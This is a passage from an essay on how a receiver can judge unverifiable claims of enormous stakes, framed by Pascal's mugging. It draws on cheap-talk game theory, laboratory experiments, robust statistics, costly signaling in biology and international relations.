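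A sender can also profit from an honest ranking. Suppose a donor gives only to causes whose estimated seriousness is above 0.6. With no information, the donor rates two causes at 0.5 each and gives to neither. A comparison raises one estimate to 2/3, and the donor gives to that cause. The donor is also better informed, though better information for each member can hurt a group. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model of a jury, a defense lawyer admits that the defendant behaved badly in one respect to stress better behavior in another, which reduces the chance of a unanimous conviction and can leave the jurors worse off. All these results assume that the sender knows about the matters being compared, so they don't help decide whether a stranger knows anything about either of two alleged dangers.

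Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, describe another way a sender with known motives can be credible. A think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other bad, with equal probability, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 percent sure that it is the good one. The think tank gets 2 units if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes, and nothing otherwise. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time.

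Suppose that the think tank always recommends reform 2, its favorite, when that reform is good, and also recommends it one time in three when reform 1 is good. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is then exactly 75 percent sure that it is good, which is just enough to act on, and can pass it half the time. The recommendation is then worth 1 unit on average to the think tank. A recommendation of reform 1 is also worth 1 unit, because the think tank makes it only when reform 1 is good, so the lawmaker always follows it. Since both recommendations are worth the same, the think tank gains nothing by lying. Lipnowski and Ravid's general point is that such a sender gains credibility by making the self-serving message less informative.

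The scandals and the reforms follow the same rule. If a sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is, every message the sender actually uses must benefit the sender equally. A receiver can test for this by asking whether the speaker would have done just as well by saying something else. The mugger's demand fails this test because saying "there is no danger, keep your money" would have earned the mugger nothing.

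Credibility of this kind is inefficient. If the lawmaker always passed reform 2 when the think tank recommended it, the lawmaker would lose nothing on average and the think tank would gain. But the think tank would then recommend it every time. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, show that, under mild assumptions, whenever free talk from a sender of this type changes what the receiver does, some other outcome would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.

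### What people do in experiments

In laboratory experiments, people are more honest and more trusting than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a version of the biased-sender game with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender, who then sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned the most by matching the true one, while the sender earned the most if the receiver's choice was d above the true number. No two people played each other more than once. When d is 4, the theory allows only babbling, in which messages have no relation to the truth, so the receiver should always choose 5.

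Over 580 plays at d = 4, the correlation between the true number and the message was 0.39, and the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice was 0.54. The theory predicts zero for both. As the theory predicts, though, the correlation between the true number and the message fell steadily as d rose, from 0.92 at d = 0.5 to 0.39 at d = 4. Players showed no clear sign of learning in one session of 31 rounds.

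Receivers lost money by trusting the messages. When d was 4, they earned an average of 65.8 points a round, but would have earned about 71.6 by choosing 5 every time. Senders earned 36.9 points, compared with a predicted 29.5. The messages were still useful, because when the message was 5 the true number averaged 3.25. Receivers who discounted messages by the right amount could have done better than both those who trusted them and those who ignored them.

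Cai and Wang explain the pattern by how many steps ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe what they are told. At the next step, a sender who expects to be believed names the number he wants chosen, and a receiver who expects that sender subtracts d. Others think further ahead. About three quarters of the participants fitted one of these types. A receiver who makes the right correction for one type of sender will therefore trust a more calculating one too much and an honest one too little. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess honesty among participants in Taiwan.

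Minozzi and Woon's *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* (2018) came close to testing the case of the official and the donor. Senders saw a number from −100 to 100 and could say only "high" or "low". In the first half of the experiment, the bias was equivalent to 0.15 on the scale used above. In theory, senders should say "low" only below −60, and receivers should respond with −80 to "low" and 20 to "high". When people played round by round, the true number averaged −47 after "low" and 31 after "high", so senders used the words closer to their ordinary meaning than the theory predicts. Receivers chose about −49 after "low", which was nearly ideal, but 44 after "high", which was too high. The experimenters expected people to become more calculating if they had to write out a complete rule before seeing the number, but senders became more candid.

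Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested whether exact numerical messages make senders artificially honest. Among 74 participants recruited in 2017, some senders had to choose a number and others could type whatever they liked. The correlation between the truth and the receiver's action was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with free text, so the excess honesty persisted and may even have grown. However, most of the gains from free text went to senders. Where theory allows only babbling, free text raised senders' earnings by about $1.16 a round. It raised receivers' earnings by only $0.14, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

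These results give a receiver some reason not to treat every free claim as noise, but they come from students whom a computer assigned to the role of sender, with a few dollars at stake. People who choose to demand money from strangers are probably less candid. Competition also seems to reduce candor. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private biases sent messages to the same receiver. They exaggerated from the start, though less than would have earned them the most, and communication broke down as they exaggerated more over time. In another experiment on competing senders, Minozzi and Woon gave some participants instructions in political language and others neutral instructions. The participants with political instructions exaggerated more in the early rounds, in proportion to their biases, but by the last round both groups were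 exaggerating persistently.

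## A few liars among honest claimants

The students in those experiments were a mixture of truth-tellers and exaggerators, as real sources of claims usually are. A standard statistical model for such mixtures is the contamination model, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964. In this model, a share 1 − e of reports follows a known process, such as honest observation with ordinary errors, and the remaining share e may follow any process. Bad reports can come from broken instruments, careless clerks or liars, and the receiver doesn't need to know which.

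### The average, the median and the majority

Suppose ten people report the size of a danger. Nine say 1 and one says a billion. The average is about 100 million, and the tenth person can move it anywhere by naming a different number. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 1 whatever the tenth person says.

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) compares estimates by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. An average of N good reports has a breakdown point of 1/(N + 1), so one bad report is enough. The median has a breakdown point of one half. If nine honest people say 1 and eight liars say a billion, the median is still 1, but a ninth liar raises it to about 500 million.

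A rule that always answers "2" never breaks down, but its answer doesn't depend on the reports. No rule that shifts with the reports, so that adding 5 to every report adds 5 to the estimate, has a breakdown point above one half. If half the reports cluster around 1 and half around a billion, nothing in them shows which half is honest.

False reports shift the median even when they are a minority. If honest reports vary as the true stakes did in the earlier table, with one in 100 above 10, their median is 1.41. The median rises to 1.5 if 10 percent of all reports are false and enormous, to 2.4 if 40 percent are, and to 7.1 if 49 percent are.

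The median also discards a lone honest report, even when its source knows something the others don't. If ten engineers inspect a dam and only one looks at the cracked side, the median engineer finds nothing wrong. Taking the median works when honest sources all observe roughly the same thing, so that the truth lies near the middle of what they say.

An adversary can also create a majority, because the limit of one half applies to reports and one person can send many. Someone who opens nine accounts can cancel out nine honest strangers. A receiver who wants the median to protect against liars therefore has to find out how many separate people sent the reports, and the reports alone aren't enough to tell.

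When honest reports are in the minority, no single estimate is safe. If a third of the reports cluster around 1, liars can supply equally tidy clusters around 1,000 and 1,000,000. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) belongs to a line of work on list-decodable learning, which returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The receiver must then choose among 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 on other grounds.

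Hearing more from one source is no substitute for hearing from many. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study a hostile sender whose messages look like those an honest sender would send if the facts were different. Suppose that an honest adviser's messages about a danger are right 80 percent of the time and a hostile adviser's are wrong 80 percent of the time. After 1,000 messages, 800 of them warnings, the receiver can be practically sure that either the danger is real and the adviser honest, or the danger is unreal and the adviser hostile, but the messages can't distinguish between these two cases. If the receiver initially saw a one in 1,000 chance that the danger was real and a 90 percent chance that the adviser was honest, the receiver should now put the chance of danger at about 0.9 percent, and another million messages in the same proportions would not change that.

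### What a single report can establish

Many claims of enormous stakes are made once, by one person, so there is no median to take. A Bayesian version of the contamination idea still applies. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, give most of the weight to the analyst's own prior and reserve a small share for any other prior. The analyst then calculates the posterior under each such mixture and reports the range.

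The woman whose caller warned of a thief had a prior of one in 1,000 and a likelihood ratio of ten. If she gives that prior 99 percent of the weight and lets the other 1 percent go to any prior at all, her overall prior could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. After the call, her credence is between 1 and 10 percent, and her expected loss on a $5,000 account is between about $49 and $500. A $20 precaution is worth taking throughout that range, so she can act without settling which prior is right.

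The range is less useful to Pascal. Suppose he reserves one part in a million for the possibility that his view of muggers is completely mistaken. His credence then runs from about 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻⁶, so the offer of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth between about 100 days and a trillion days. The top of the range comes almost entirely from that one part in a million, rather than from his considered opinion of muggers.

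Berger and Berliner narrow the range by restricting the alternatives, for example to priors with a single symmetric peak. They also examine choosing the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable. This is sensible when the data come from nature, but if the data are a mugger's statement, it would put the reserved weight on whatever best explains the statement, which is usually that the statement is true. The claimant would in effect be choosing part of the receiver's prior.

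Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe a general tradeoff between robustness and learning. Tight constraints on how probable the data can be make conclusions robust but prevent learning. As an analyst relaxes them, learning becomes possible but the conclusions become brittle.

The receiver may also be unsure how liars behave. Credence in the report of Laplace's witness should be anywhere from 0.9 percent to certainty, depending on how often liars name ticket 79. A receiver who knows nothing about liars' habits can't narrow this range, so one report establishes very little. Further independent witnesses who agree raise the lower end quickly, to 42 percent with three witnesses, 87 percent with four and 98 percent with five. If one person poses as all five, the lower end stays at 0.9 percent.

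### A liar who knows the receiver's rule

Contamination models allow false reports to be anything, but most liars want something in particular, which makes them more predictable. The following simple model illustrates this and can be solved by hand.

A share 1 − e of sources are honest and report their true stakes, s. The rest are liars who have nothing at stake and want the largest response they can get. The receiver's response to each claim equals the expected stakes given that claim. Liars know the receiver responds this way, and the receiver knows that they know.

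In equilibrium, the receiver fully believes every claim up to a cap, x*, and responds to every larger claim with exactly x*. Liars never make claims below the cap, because those would bring a smaller response, so these claims come only from honest sources. Liars instead spread their claims over the values above the cap. If claims of 5 and 7 were both above the cap and 7 brought a larger response, liars would switch to 7 until its lower credibility removed the difference.

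For a claim of size x, where x is above the cap x*, the stakes are x if the claim is honest and zero if it is not. For the expected stakes to equal x*, the chance that the claim is honest must be x*/x. Above the cap, this chance therefore falls in inverse proportion to the size of the claim. A claim ten times the cap has a 10 percent chance of being honest, and one a million times the cap has a one in a million chance.

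This chance also fixes the number of lies at each size. For every honest claim of x there must be (x − x*)/x* false ones. Adding these up over all sizes and setting the total equal to the number of liars gives

x* · e/(1 − e) = E[max(s − x*, 0)],

where the right-hand side is the average amount by which honest sources' stakes exceed the cap, counting zero for those that don't. In other words, what liars receive in total equals what honest sources with large stakes lose by the cap.

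The table gives the cap for three distributions of true stakes.

| Share of liars, e | Stakes uniform from 0 to 1 | Density 2/s³ from 1 up | Density about 1/s² from 1 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 31.6 | about 4,400 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 9.9 | about 630 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 3 | 76 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 1 | 10.5 |

If honest sources' stakes have density 2/s³ and one source in ten is a liar, the response is capped at 3. One honest source in nine has stakes above 3, so honest sources and liars are equally common among claims above the cap. Half of the liars claim stakes above about 10, which only one honest source in 100 has. Liars are a tenth of the sources but receive a sixth of the total response. An honest source with stakes of 300 receives 3, the same as a liar, and cannot get more by talking.

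The equilibrium also picks out a row of the earlier table on how liars choose their numbers. When true stakes have a density of 2/s³, the lies thin out as 1/x², the borderline case in that table. There the pattern was an assumption, while here it follows from the liars' own interest. A commenter under *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* suggested simply adopting a prior that shrinks as 1/X for bets with an expected value of X. In the model that rate describes credence after hearing a claim, and it applies only above the cap. (The leverage penalty uses a similar rate for a different reason.)

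The cap depends on the average true stakes being finite. If the density is 1/s² with no upper limit, the average is infinite, and so is the right-hand side of the equation for any cap. Honest claims of enormous size are then too common for any number of liars to dilute, and a liar can always do better with some larger claim. Setting a largest possible stake restores the cap, which grows very slowly as that limit rises. With one liar in ten, the cap is 76 if the largest possible stake is a million, about 190 if it is a trillion, and about 2,000 if it is 10¹⁰⁰. A receiver who is unsure how large stakes can get may therefore have a fairly good idea of the cap, provided there is some limit.

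Errors about e matter more. A receiver can easily underestimate e, because it is a share of claims and a liar can make several. Suppose that one source in ten lies and each liar sends ten claims under different names. False claims are then 53 percent of all claims, which is enough to break a median, and the response to every claim falls to 0.95 in the second column of the table. That is less than the smallest genuine stake, so honest sources no longer influence the response. Each liar still gains by sending ten claims, because it gets ten responses of 0.95 instead of one of 3.

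### Credulous receivers

Several economic models mix honest and calculating parties, and most also find that large claims bunch together and lose meaning. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) extends the Crawford–Sobel game to include senders who always tell the truth and receivers who believe whatever they hear. The other senders exaggerate, the other receivers discount the claims they hear, and messages cluster. Chen also finds that a sceptical receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a smaller action.

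That happens if some receivers are credulous, though not in the illustration, where the response stays flat above the cap. Suppose stakes are uniform from 0 to 1, one claimant in ten is a liar, and one receiver in five takes every claim literally. A liar gets more from the credulous by claiming 1 than by claiming 0.7, so liars crowd toward the boldest claims until sceptics respond less to those claims. Sceptics believe claims up to 0.67, and their response then falls, reaching 0.59 for a claim of 1. If claims had no upper limit, liars would keep raising them, because each increase would get more from the credulous fifth.

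*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) studies credulous receivers and a sender with a modest bias, like the official in the shortage example. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and half of all donors are credulous. The official adds 0.2 to every true figure up to 0.76, and claims 1 for anything more serious. Sceptical donors subtract 0.2 and learn the exact truth, except when the claim is 1, when they send 0.88. With no credulous donors, the official could have distinguished only two levels of seriousness. Credulous donors improve communication because they would send far more than the official wants if the official exaggerated any further.

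Teaching donors to be suspicious can increase their losses. If all donors were credulous, their average loss would be about 0.009, compared with 0.031 if all were sceptical, because always giving the official 0.1 too much does less damage than the vagueness that suspicion causes. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating naive receivers can reduce the information that reaches everyone, and that reducing the sender's bias works better. This depends on the sender wanting only a limited amount. Pascal's mugger has no such limit, so credulous receivers would do nothing to limit his claims.

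Ottaviani and Squintani point out that in Cai and Wang's data, senders chose the highest message, 9, in 57 percent of cases when the bias was large, and high messages carried less information than low ones. The illustration predicts the same pattern. It also predicts a flat response to the top messages, but the students were too trusting.

The published model closest to the illustration may be one from 2003 by Morgan and Stocken, which Ottaviani and Squintani summarise. The sender is either biased or unbiased, and the receiver does not know which. The receiver learns low states exactly, because a biased sender does not want to imitate a report of low stakes, but learns high states only as broad ranges. The unbiased sender in that model chooses words strategically, whereas the honest source in the illustration just tells the truth. *Honesty vs. advocacy* compares these two kinds of good sender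 and finds that neither is always better for the receiver or for the biased sender.

The sender's payoff is also capped when they control a report only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses a sender who commissions a study and can rewrite its findings with some probability. A sender who can rewrite the report always chooses the finding that benefits them most, which limits how much they can gain from any favourable finding. The paper also shows that the receiver can benefit when rewriting is more likely.

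### When the honest exaggerate too

The cap depends on honest sources reporting their stakes literally. Some departures are harmless. If everyone with real stakes doubles the figure and the receiver knows it, the receiver halves each claim and nothing else changes.

The cap falls when people with real stakes also exaggerate strategically. In the example with density 2/s³ and one liar in ten, a person with genuine stakes of 1.2 can get a response of 3 by claiming more than 3. If one in five of those with real stakes does this, the cap falls from 3 to 2.4. If half do, it falls to 2.0. Claims below the cap remain fully credible, because only literal people still make them, but they become rarer as more people exaggerate. When everyone exaggerates, every claim gets the same response of 1.8, the average stakes across all sources, and the claims carry no information. This is the babbling described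 in the previous section. The example suggests that a receiver gains more from knowing how many sources are literal than from knowing how many have nothing at stake.

Claims can still carry some information when no source is honest by nature, if lies are sometimes caught. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes a 2018 model by Dziuda and Salas in which the source always wants a larger response and the receiver detects any lie with a fixed probability. Sources with low stakes lie and claim high ones, while those with moderate and high stakes tell the truth. A claim above a boundary l that isn't detected as a lie gets a response of exactly l, so the response is again capped.

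If stakes are uniform from 0 to 1 and the receiver detects half of all lies, the boundary is 0.6. Sources with stakes below 0.4 lie. They get 0.6 when undetected and 0.2, the average stakes of a liar, when caught, which averages 0.4. A source with stakes of 0.5 therefore does better by telling the truth. The receiver learns the exact stakes when they are between 0.4 and 0.6. That range widens to 0.15–0.85 if detection catches 90 percent of lies, and nearly vanishes if it catches 10 percent. Unlike in the illustration, the model determines the share of liars. People lie because their real stakes are small, and fear of being taken for one of them keeps the rest truthful.

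Better lie detection does not always help. Min and Ederer study a sender who commits in advance to a policy for what to say in each circumstance. As detection improves, this sender lies more often to compensate, and while the chance of detection is low, neither side ends up better or worse off.

In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver can check a claim at a cost. In the receiver's best equilibrium, sources with the highest stakes make precise claims, those with the lowest stakes imitate them, and the receiver checks these claims at random. Sources in the middle make a vague but true claim that the receiver never checks. The information from the checks is worth exactly their cost, so the receiver's whole gain comes from the lies that the threat of a check prevents. Checking helps only if its cost is low and the receiver does not already expect high stakes, because when the receiver does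 expect them, lies are too rare to be worth looking for.

A check that shows only that a claim is false deters exaggeration better than one that also shows the true stakes, when both take the same effort. If a check reveals the true stakes, a source with stakes of 0.5 who claims 0.9 gets 0.5 when caught and more when not, so exaggerating carries no risk. If it reveals only the lie, a caught source gets the low response that liars get on average. This threat works on people who have something to lose by being disbelieved, but not on Pascal's mugger, because a check can at worst deny him a wallet he wouldn't otherwise have had.

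## Claims that cost something to make

Pascal's mugger loses nothing if a check exposes him, so a receiver might ask him for a costly signal, which is an action that supports a claim because it would not be worthwhile for a sender whose claim is false. How much the sender gives up matters less than whether a sender with a false claim would give up as much.

### Who would pay

Suppose a relief fund's help is worth 10 units to someone in need and 3 units to someone who is getting by, and the fund cannot tell them apart. It offers help to anyone who completes a tedious application, and the time and trouble of applying amount to a loss of 5 units. A needy person gains 5 by applying, while someone who is getting by would lose 2 and so doesn't apply. The fund can believe every applicant, and any loss between 3 and 10 units would have had the same effect.

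A cost separates truthful senders from liars only if the truthful still gain after bearing it and liars do not. Suppose a fund's help is worth 10 to a needy person and 3 to someone who is getting by. If applying costs less than 3, some people who are getting by will apply too. For example, suppose it costs 2, one person in three is needy, and the fund will help an applicant only if the chance of real need is at least one half. In equilibrium all the needy and half of the others apply, and the fund helps two applicants in three. A needy person then gains 10 × 2/3 − 2, or about 4.7. The gain would be nearly 7 at a cost just above 3, and only 1 at a cost of 9. The needy therefore do best when the cost is barely high enough to keep everyone else out.

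The fund can separate its applicants because the needy gain more from help. A signal also works if it is easier for the truthful to send. In the standard example, from the economist Michael Spence (1973), employers cannot see which job applicants are able, but able people find education easier. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful.

### What a mugger could prove

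In Yudkowsky's version of the mugging, making the stranger burn money can't show whether his powers are real, because he gains the same five dollars either way. If the receiver tells him to burn four dollars first, a real wizard and a fraud would both agree, since each would still gain a dollar. If he has to burn six, both would refuse. A dollar may mean nothing to a being from outside the Matrix, but then his asking for five dollars would be hard to explain.

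Someone who warns of a danger, unlike someone who makes a threat, may care about the victims. A woman who believes that a dam is about to fail might spend her savings to get the town evacuated, while a liar hoping for a $5 reward would spend less than $5. The amount needed to deter a liar depends on what the liar could gain, not on how many lives the claim involves. But the woman's spending shows only that she believes what she says. If, for every person who is right, 1,000 sincere but mistaken people would spend as much, no payment, however large, can raise the odds of danger above 1 to 1,000.

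A mugger could prove more by demonstrating his powers. Someone who really controlled the simulation could perhaps easily make the moon vanish for a minute, which no fraud could do. The value of a lesser feat as evidence depends on how hard it is to fake. If any real wizard could perform a feat that only one fraud in a million could stage, seeing it would raise Pascal's credence from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁰. If his values have a ceiling of a billion units, the best possible offer would then be worth a tenth of his wallet, and he should still refuse. If his values have no ceiling, a large enough offer would have persuaded him to pay even without the feat.

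A demonstration is also direct evidence only of the powers it requires. Someone who makes a table float has shown some control over tables, but this is weak evidence of control over 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, and weaker evidence of an intention to keep a promise. A being with power over ten people could perform most of the feats a being with power over a trillion could, so those feats do little to distinguish the two.

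### When a bigger lie costs more

Many lies are possible but costly to tell. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to the Crawford–Sobel game, which rises ever more steeply as the claim gets further from the truth. The cost may come from penalties after random audits, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

In the example of the official and the donor, the official sees a shortage s between 0 and 1 and wants help equal to s + 0.1. Suppose the official now suffers a penalty for lying equal to k times the square of the exaggeration. With k = 1, an official who sees 0.5 claims 0.6, and the donor subtracts 0.1 and sends 0.5. The official gets no more help than the shortage calls for, but would get less by telling the truth, because the donor would take a claim of 0.5 to mean a shortage of about 0.4. Nearly every sender in Kartik's model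 therefore exaggerates, and suffers the penalty, without deceiving the receiver.

This fails near the top of the scale because no claim can exceed 1. With k = 1, every official who sees more than 0.86 claims 1, so the donor cannot tell them apart and responds to all of them with 0.93. Kartik proves that some officials at the top make the same claim however large the penalty for lying.

| Cost of lying, k | Claim by an official who sees 0.5 | Shortages that share the top claim | Donor's typical error |
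|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free talk) | "large" | 0.3 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.62 to 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 to 1 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.002 |

The penalty for lying can benefit the official too. At k = 1, the official's average loss, including the penalty, is about 0.019, compared with 0.041 when lying carries no penalty. The penalty can also make claims informative when the official always wants a larger response. If the official's bias is 1, even an official with no shortage wants the largest response, so claims carry no information without a penalty. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, they begin to carry information once k exceeds 0.75.

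Kartik also lets senders be vague or silent without penalty. In these equilibria, the receiver treats a vague claim as an admission of the lowest stakes it covers, so the sender gains nothing by being vague. A receiver can reason similarly about a mugger who says he could easily prove his powers but doesn't, unless the mugger has some other reason to hold back.

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that if the scale has no top, every sender can reveal the exact truth through an inflated claim, even when lying costs very little. With the official's numbers, the exaggeration settles at about 0.1/k for all but the smallest shortages, which is 0.1 when k is 1 and 100 when k is 0.001. The receiver subtracts the exaggeration and loses nothing. The official bears a cost of k times its square, which is 0.01 in the first case and 10 in the second, so senders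 bear a higher total cost when a lie of any given size costs less.

Receivers who take claims literally do lose. Kartik and his co-authors describe a financial analyst who wants investors, on average, to value a stock $10 too highly. If half of them are naive, the analyst overstates the value by $20. The sophisticated half subtract the $20 and the naive half overpay by $20, so the average valuation is $10 too high, as the analyst wanted. If only one investor in ten is naive, the analyst has to overstate the value by $100 to get the same average, so each naive investor is deceived more when there are fewer of them.

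Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception, which these examples mix. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener with less accurate beliefs than some other available message would have. The analyst lies to all the investors but deceives only the naive ones.

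In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) give lying and deception separate costs. The cost of lying grows with the distance between the message and what literal truthfulness would require, while the cost of deception grows with the distance between what the receiver comes to believe and what the sender believes. Language is also imperfect in their model, so a literally true message may mislead, as when an honest list of grades gives the wrong impression of a job applicant's ability.

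Suppose the true stakes and the imperfection of language both have a standard deviation of 1. The sender knows the true stakes, and the deception cost has a weight of 1. If the lying cost also has a weight of 1, the sender exaggerates by 0.62 on average, and 28 percent of the variance in the receiver's initial beliefs remains. If the weight of the lying cost falls to 0.01, only 0.01 percent remains, because the sender has less reason to avoid exaggerating to convey the true stakes. But the average exaggeration rises to 99, and the sender's expected loss rises from 0.38 to 49. As the lying cost shrinks toward zero, communication approaches perfection and the sender's losses grow without limit. At exactly zero, equilibria of this kind convey nothing, and only coarse messages like the official's "small" and "large" can inform the receiver.

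Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking that limit literally, and expect that a sender facing such losses would stay silent if possible. Their result also requires the deception cost, because without it a lower lying cost produces more exaggeration but no more information. Pascal's mugger bears neither cost, since he would be happy for Pascal to believe something false, and saying 3↑↑↑↑3 is hardly more effort than saying 3.

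### Begging chicks

Hungry chicks beg for food, but well-fed chicks want more food too. The biologist H. C. J. Godfray (1991) explained how parents might still tell which chick is hungry. In his model, as summarized in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, begging costs every chick the same, but food benefits a chick in poor condition more, so that chick begs harder. Begging then works like the fund's application, but with many levels of effort instead of one. According to *One problem, too many solutions*, Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson later showed that in this model the cost of a chick's begging is proportional to the cost of the food to the parent, and that the proportion depends only on how closely parent and chick are related.

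John Maynard Smith (1991) reduced the problem to the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the Elizabethan soldier and poet who, by tradition, gave his water to another wounded man. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, set it out as follows. A child is needy or healthy, and a parent who cannot see which may give it some resource. Going without costs a needy child a units of fitness and a healthy child b units, where a is larger. Giving costs the parent d, signaling costs the child c, and each counts the other's fitness at a fraction k of its own, where k is their relatedness. Honest signaling is stable if

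a ≥ c + kd ≥ b,

provided that the parent wants to feed only the needy child, which requires a ≥ d/k ≥ b.

The term kd is the child's own share of the harm it does by taking from its parent. If a = 0.8, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5, that share is 0.15, and the signal must cost between 0.25 and 0.65. For strangers, it would have to cost between 0.4 and 0.8 to separate needy from healthy children, though a parent who cared nothing for the child would have no reason to respond. A shared interest thus lowers the cost needed to separate them.

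Honest signaling can last when the condition is met, but it may not arise. Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 randomly chosen games that met the condition, with 1,000 starting populations in each. In almost half of the games, hardly any population evolved toward full honesty. When they offered children both a signal that took a lot to send and one that took little, partial honesty evolved far more often. Under partial honesty, needy children always signal, some healthy children also do, and parents respond only some of the time, as the fund did with its two-unit application. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had learning programs play the game and found that in most cases the best outcome was for the parent to give without any signal.

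Real bird parents vary in how they respond to begging. *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (Caro, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) combined 1,544 correlations from 306 studies of 143 bird species. On average, parents favored the chicks that begged more, but in 17 of the 61 species with suitable data they did not. Parents responded more to begging in good conditions, while in poor conditions they relied more on body size and colorful mouths, which take time and resources to grow. Chicks in worse condition begged more in species that usually raise the whole brood, but not in species where some chicks usually starve.

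Caro and colleagues argue that parents respond to need when they can feed every chick, and otherwise favor the chicks most likely to survive. They acknowledge that begging may instead be less informative in bad times, because all the chicks are hungry. The data are correlations across species, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Under either one, a receiver's interest in claims of need depends on how much the receiver has to give.

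Biologists also dispute whether begging harms nestlings enough for Godfray's explanation to hold. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* reports no harm from extra begging, while *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* reports that in southern shrikes the harm to nestlings' immune systems outweighed the gains. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue that an honest signal need not be costly, as long as a cheat would lose more than it gained by cheating. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment with human participants that tested this idea against the older view that high costs to good senders are enough to keep signals honest. The results supported trade-offs that differ with the sender's condition.

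The relief fund could use the same principle. It could replace the application with a signed statement, investigate one claimant in five, and fine each false claimant it finds 20 units. A lie would then cost 4 units on average and gain 3, so nobody without need would claim, and those in need would keep all 10 units of their benefit. This works only if an investigator can establish the truth. If a receiver pays a mugger and no one dies, no evidence remains to show whether anyone was in danger.

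### Sunk costs and tied hands

Governments that threaten each other also have to show that they mean it. The political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of doing so in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands, for example by making a public commitment that its leaders would lose support at home for breaking. If the other side gives way, a government that tied its hands loses nothing, whereas one that mobilized has already spent the money.

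In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average when they tie their hands by making it damaging to themselves to back down. This also raises the risk of war, because a leader may then fight over something that would not otherwise have been worth a war.

Tied hands are evidence of what a sender will do, and only indirectly of what the sender can do. If the man with a bomb in the school starts a timer that only he can stop, he has answered the question of whether he would really light the fuse, but the police still need to know whether the bomb is real. Someone who issues a warning can do something similar by staking a reputation on a date. (How trust builds or wears away over repeated warnings is the subject of a later section.)

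### Burning money in the laboratory

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested whether people will pay to be believed. Their 220 participants at the University of Amsterdam played 45 rounds of a game like that of the official and the donor. The sender saw a number from 0 to 10, sent a free message, and could also burn up to 100 points in view of the receiver, who then chose a number. A perfect match earned the receiver 60 points. The sender earned 60 if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by exactly the bias, which was 1, 2 or 4 in different groups, and if the sender burned nothing.

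In theory, senders could reveal every number exactly by burning money alone, if they burned 2 × bias points for each unit of the true number. At that rate, the gain from claiming a slightly higher number exactly equals the extra points burned. But this is a bad deal for senders. With a bias of 4, a sender who saw 10 would have to burn 80 points to earn at most 60. Even with a bias of 1, a sender would burn 10 points on average, whereas they would lose only about 8 if the receiver learned nothing.

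Participants mostly relied on words. In the last 20 rounds with a bias of 1, senders whose number was in the top quarter burned nothing 69 percent of the time and never burned more than 5 points. With a bias of 4, 42 percent of such senders burned something, and 14 percent burned more than 10 points. They earned 7.9 points on average, compared with 5.5 for those who burned nothing. Senders with lower numbers did worse if they burned points.

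Senders exaggerated less when they burned more money. Among messages above 9 with a bias of 4, senders exaggerated by 0.15 less for each point they burned, but receivers reduced their discount by only 0.09, so they gave burned money less credit than it deserved. With a bias of 1, the figures were 0.54 and 0.52, so receivers judged it almost exactly right.

Of the models that de Haan and colleagues compared, Kartik's, which treats lying as unpleasant in itself, best fitted the senders' behavior. The estimated unpleasantness was lower when the bias, the gap between the sender's and receiver's interests, was larger. Perhaps people mind lying less to someone whose interests are further from their own, in which case a stranger's conscience would be a weaker safeguard when interests diverge more. However, participants earned only about 32 euros on average for the whole session, and the researchers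 assigned the senders their role.

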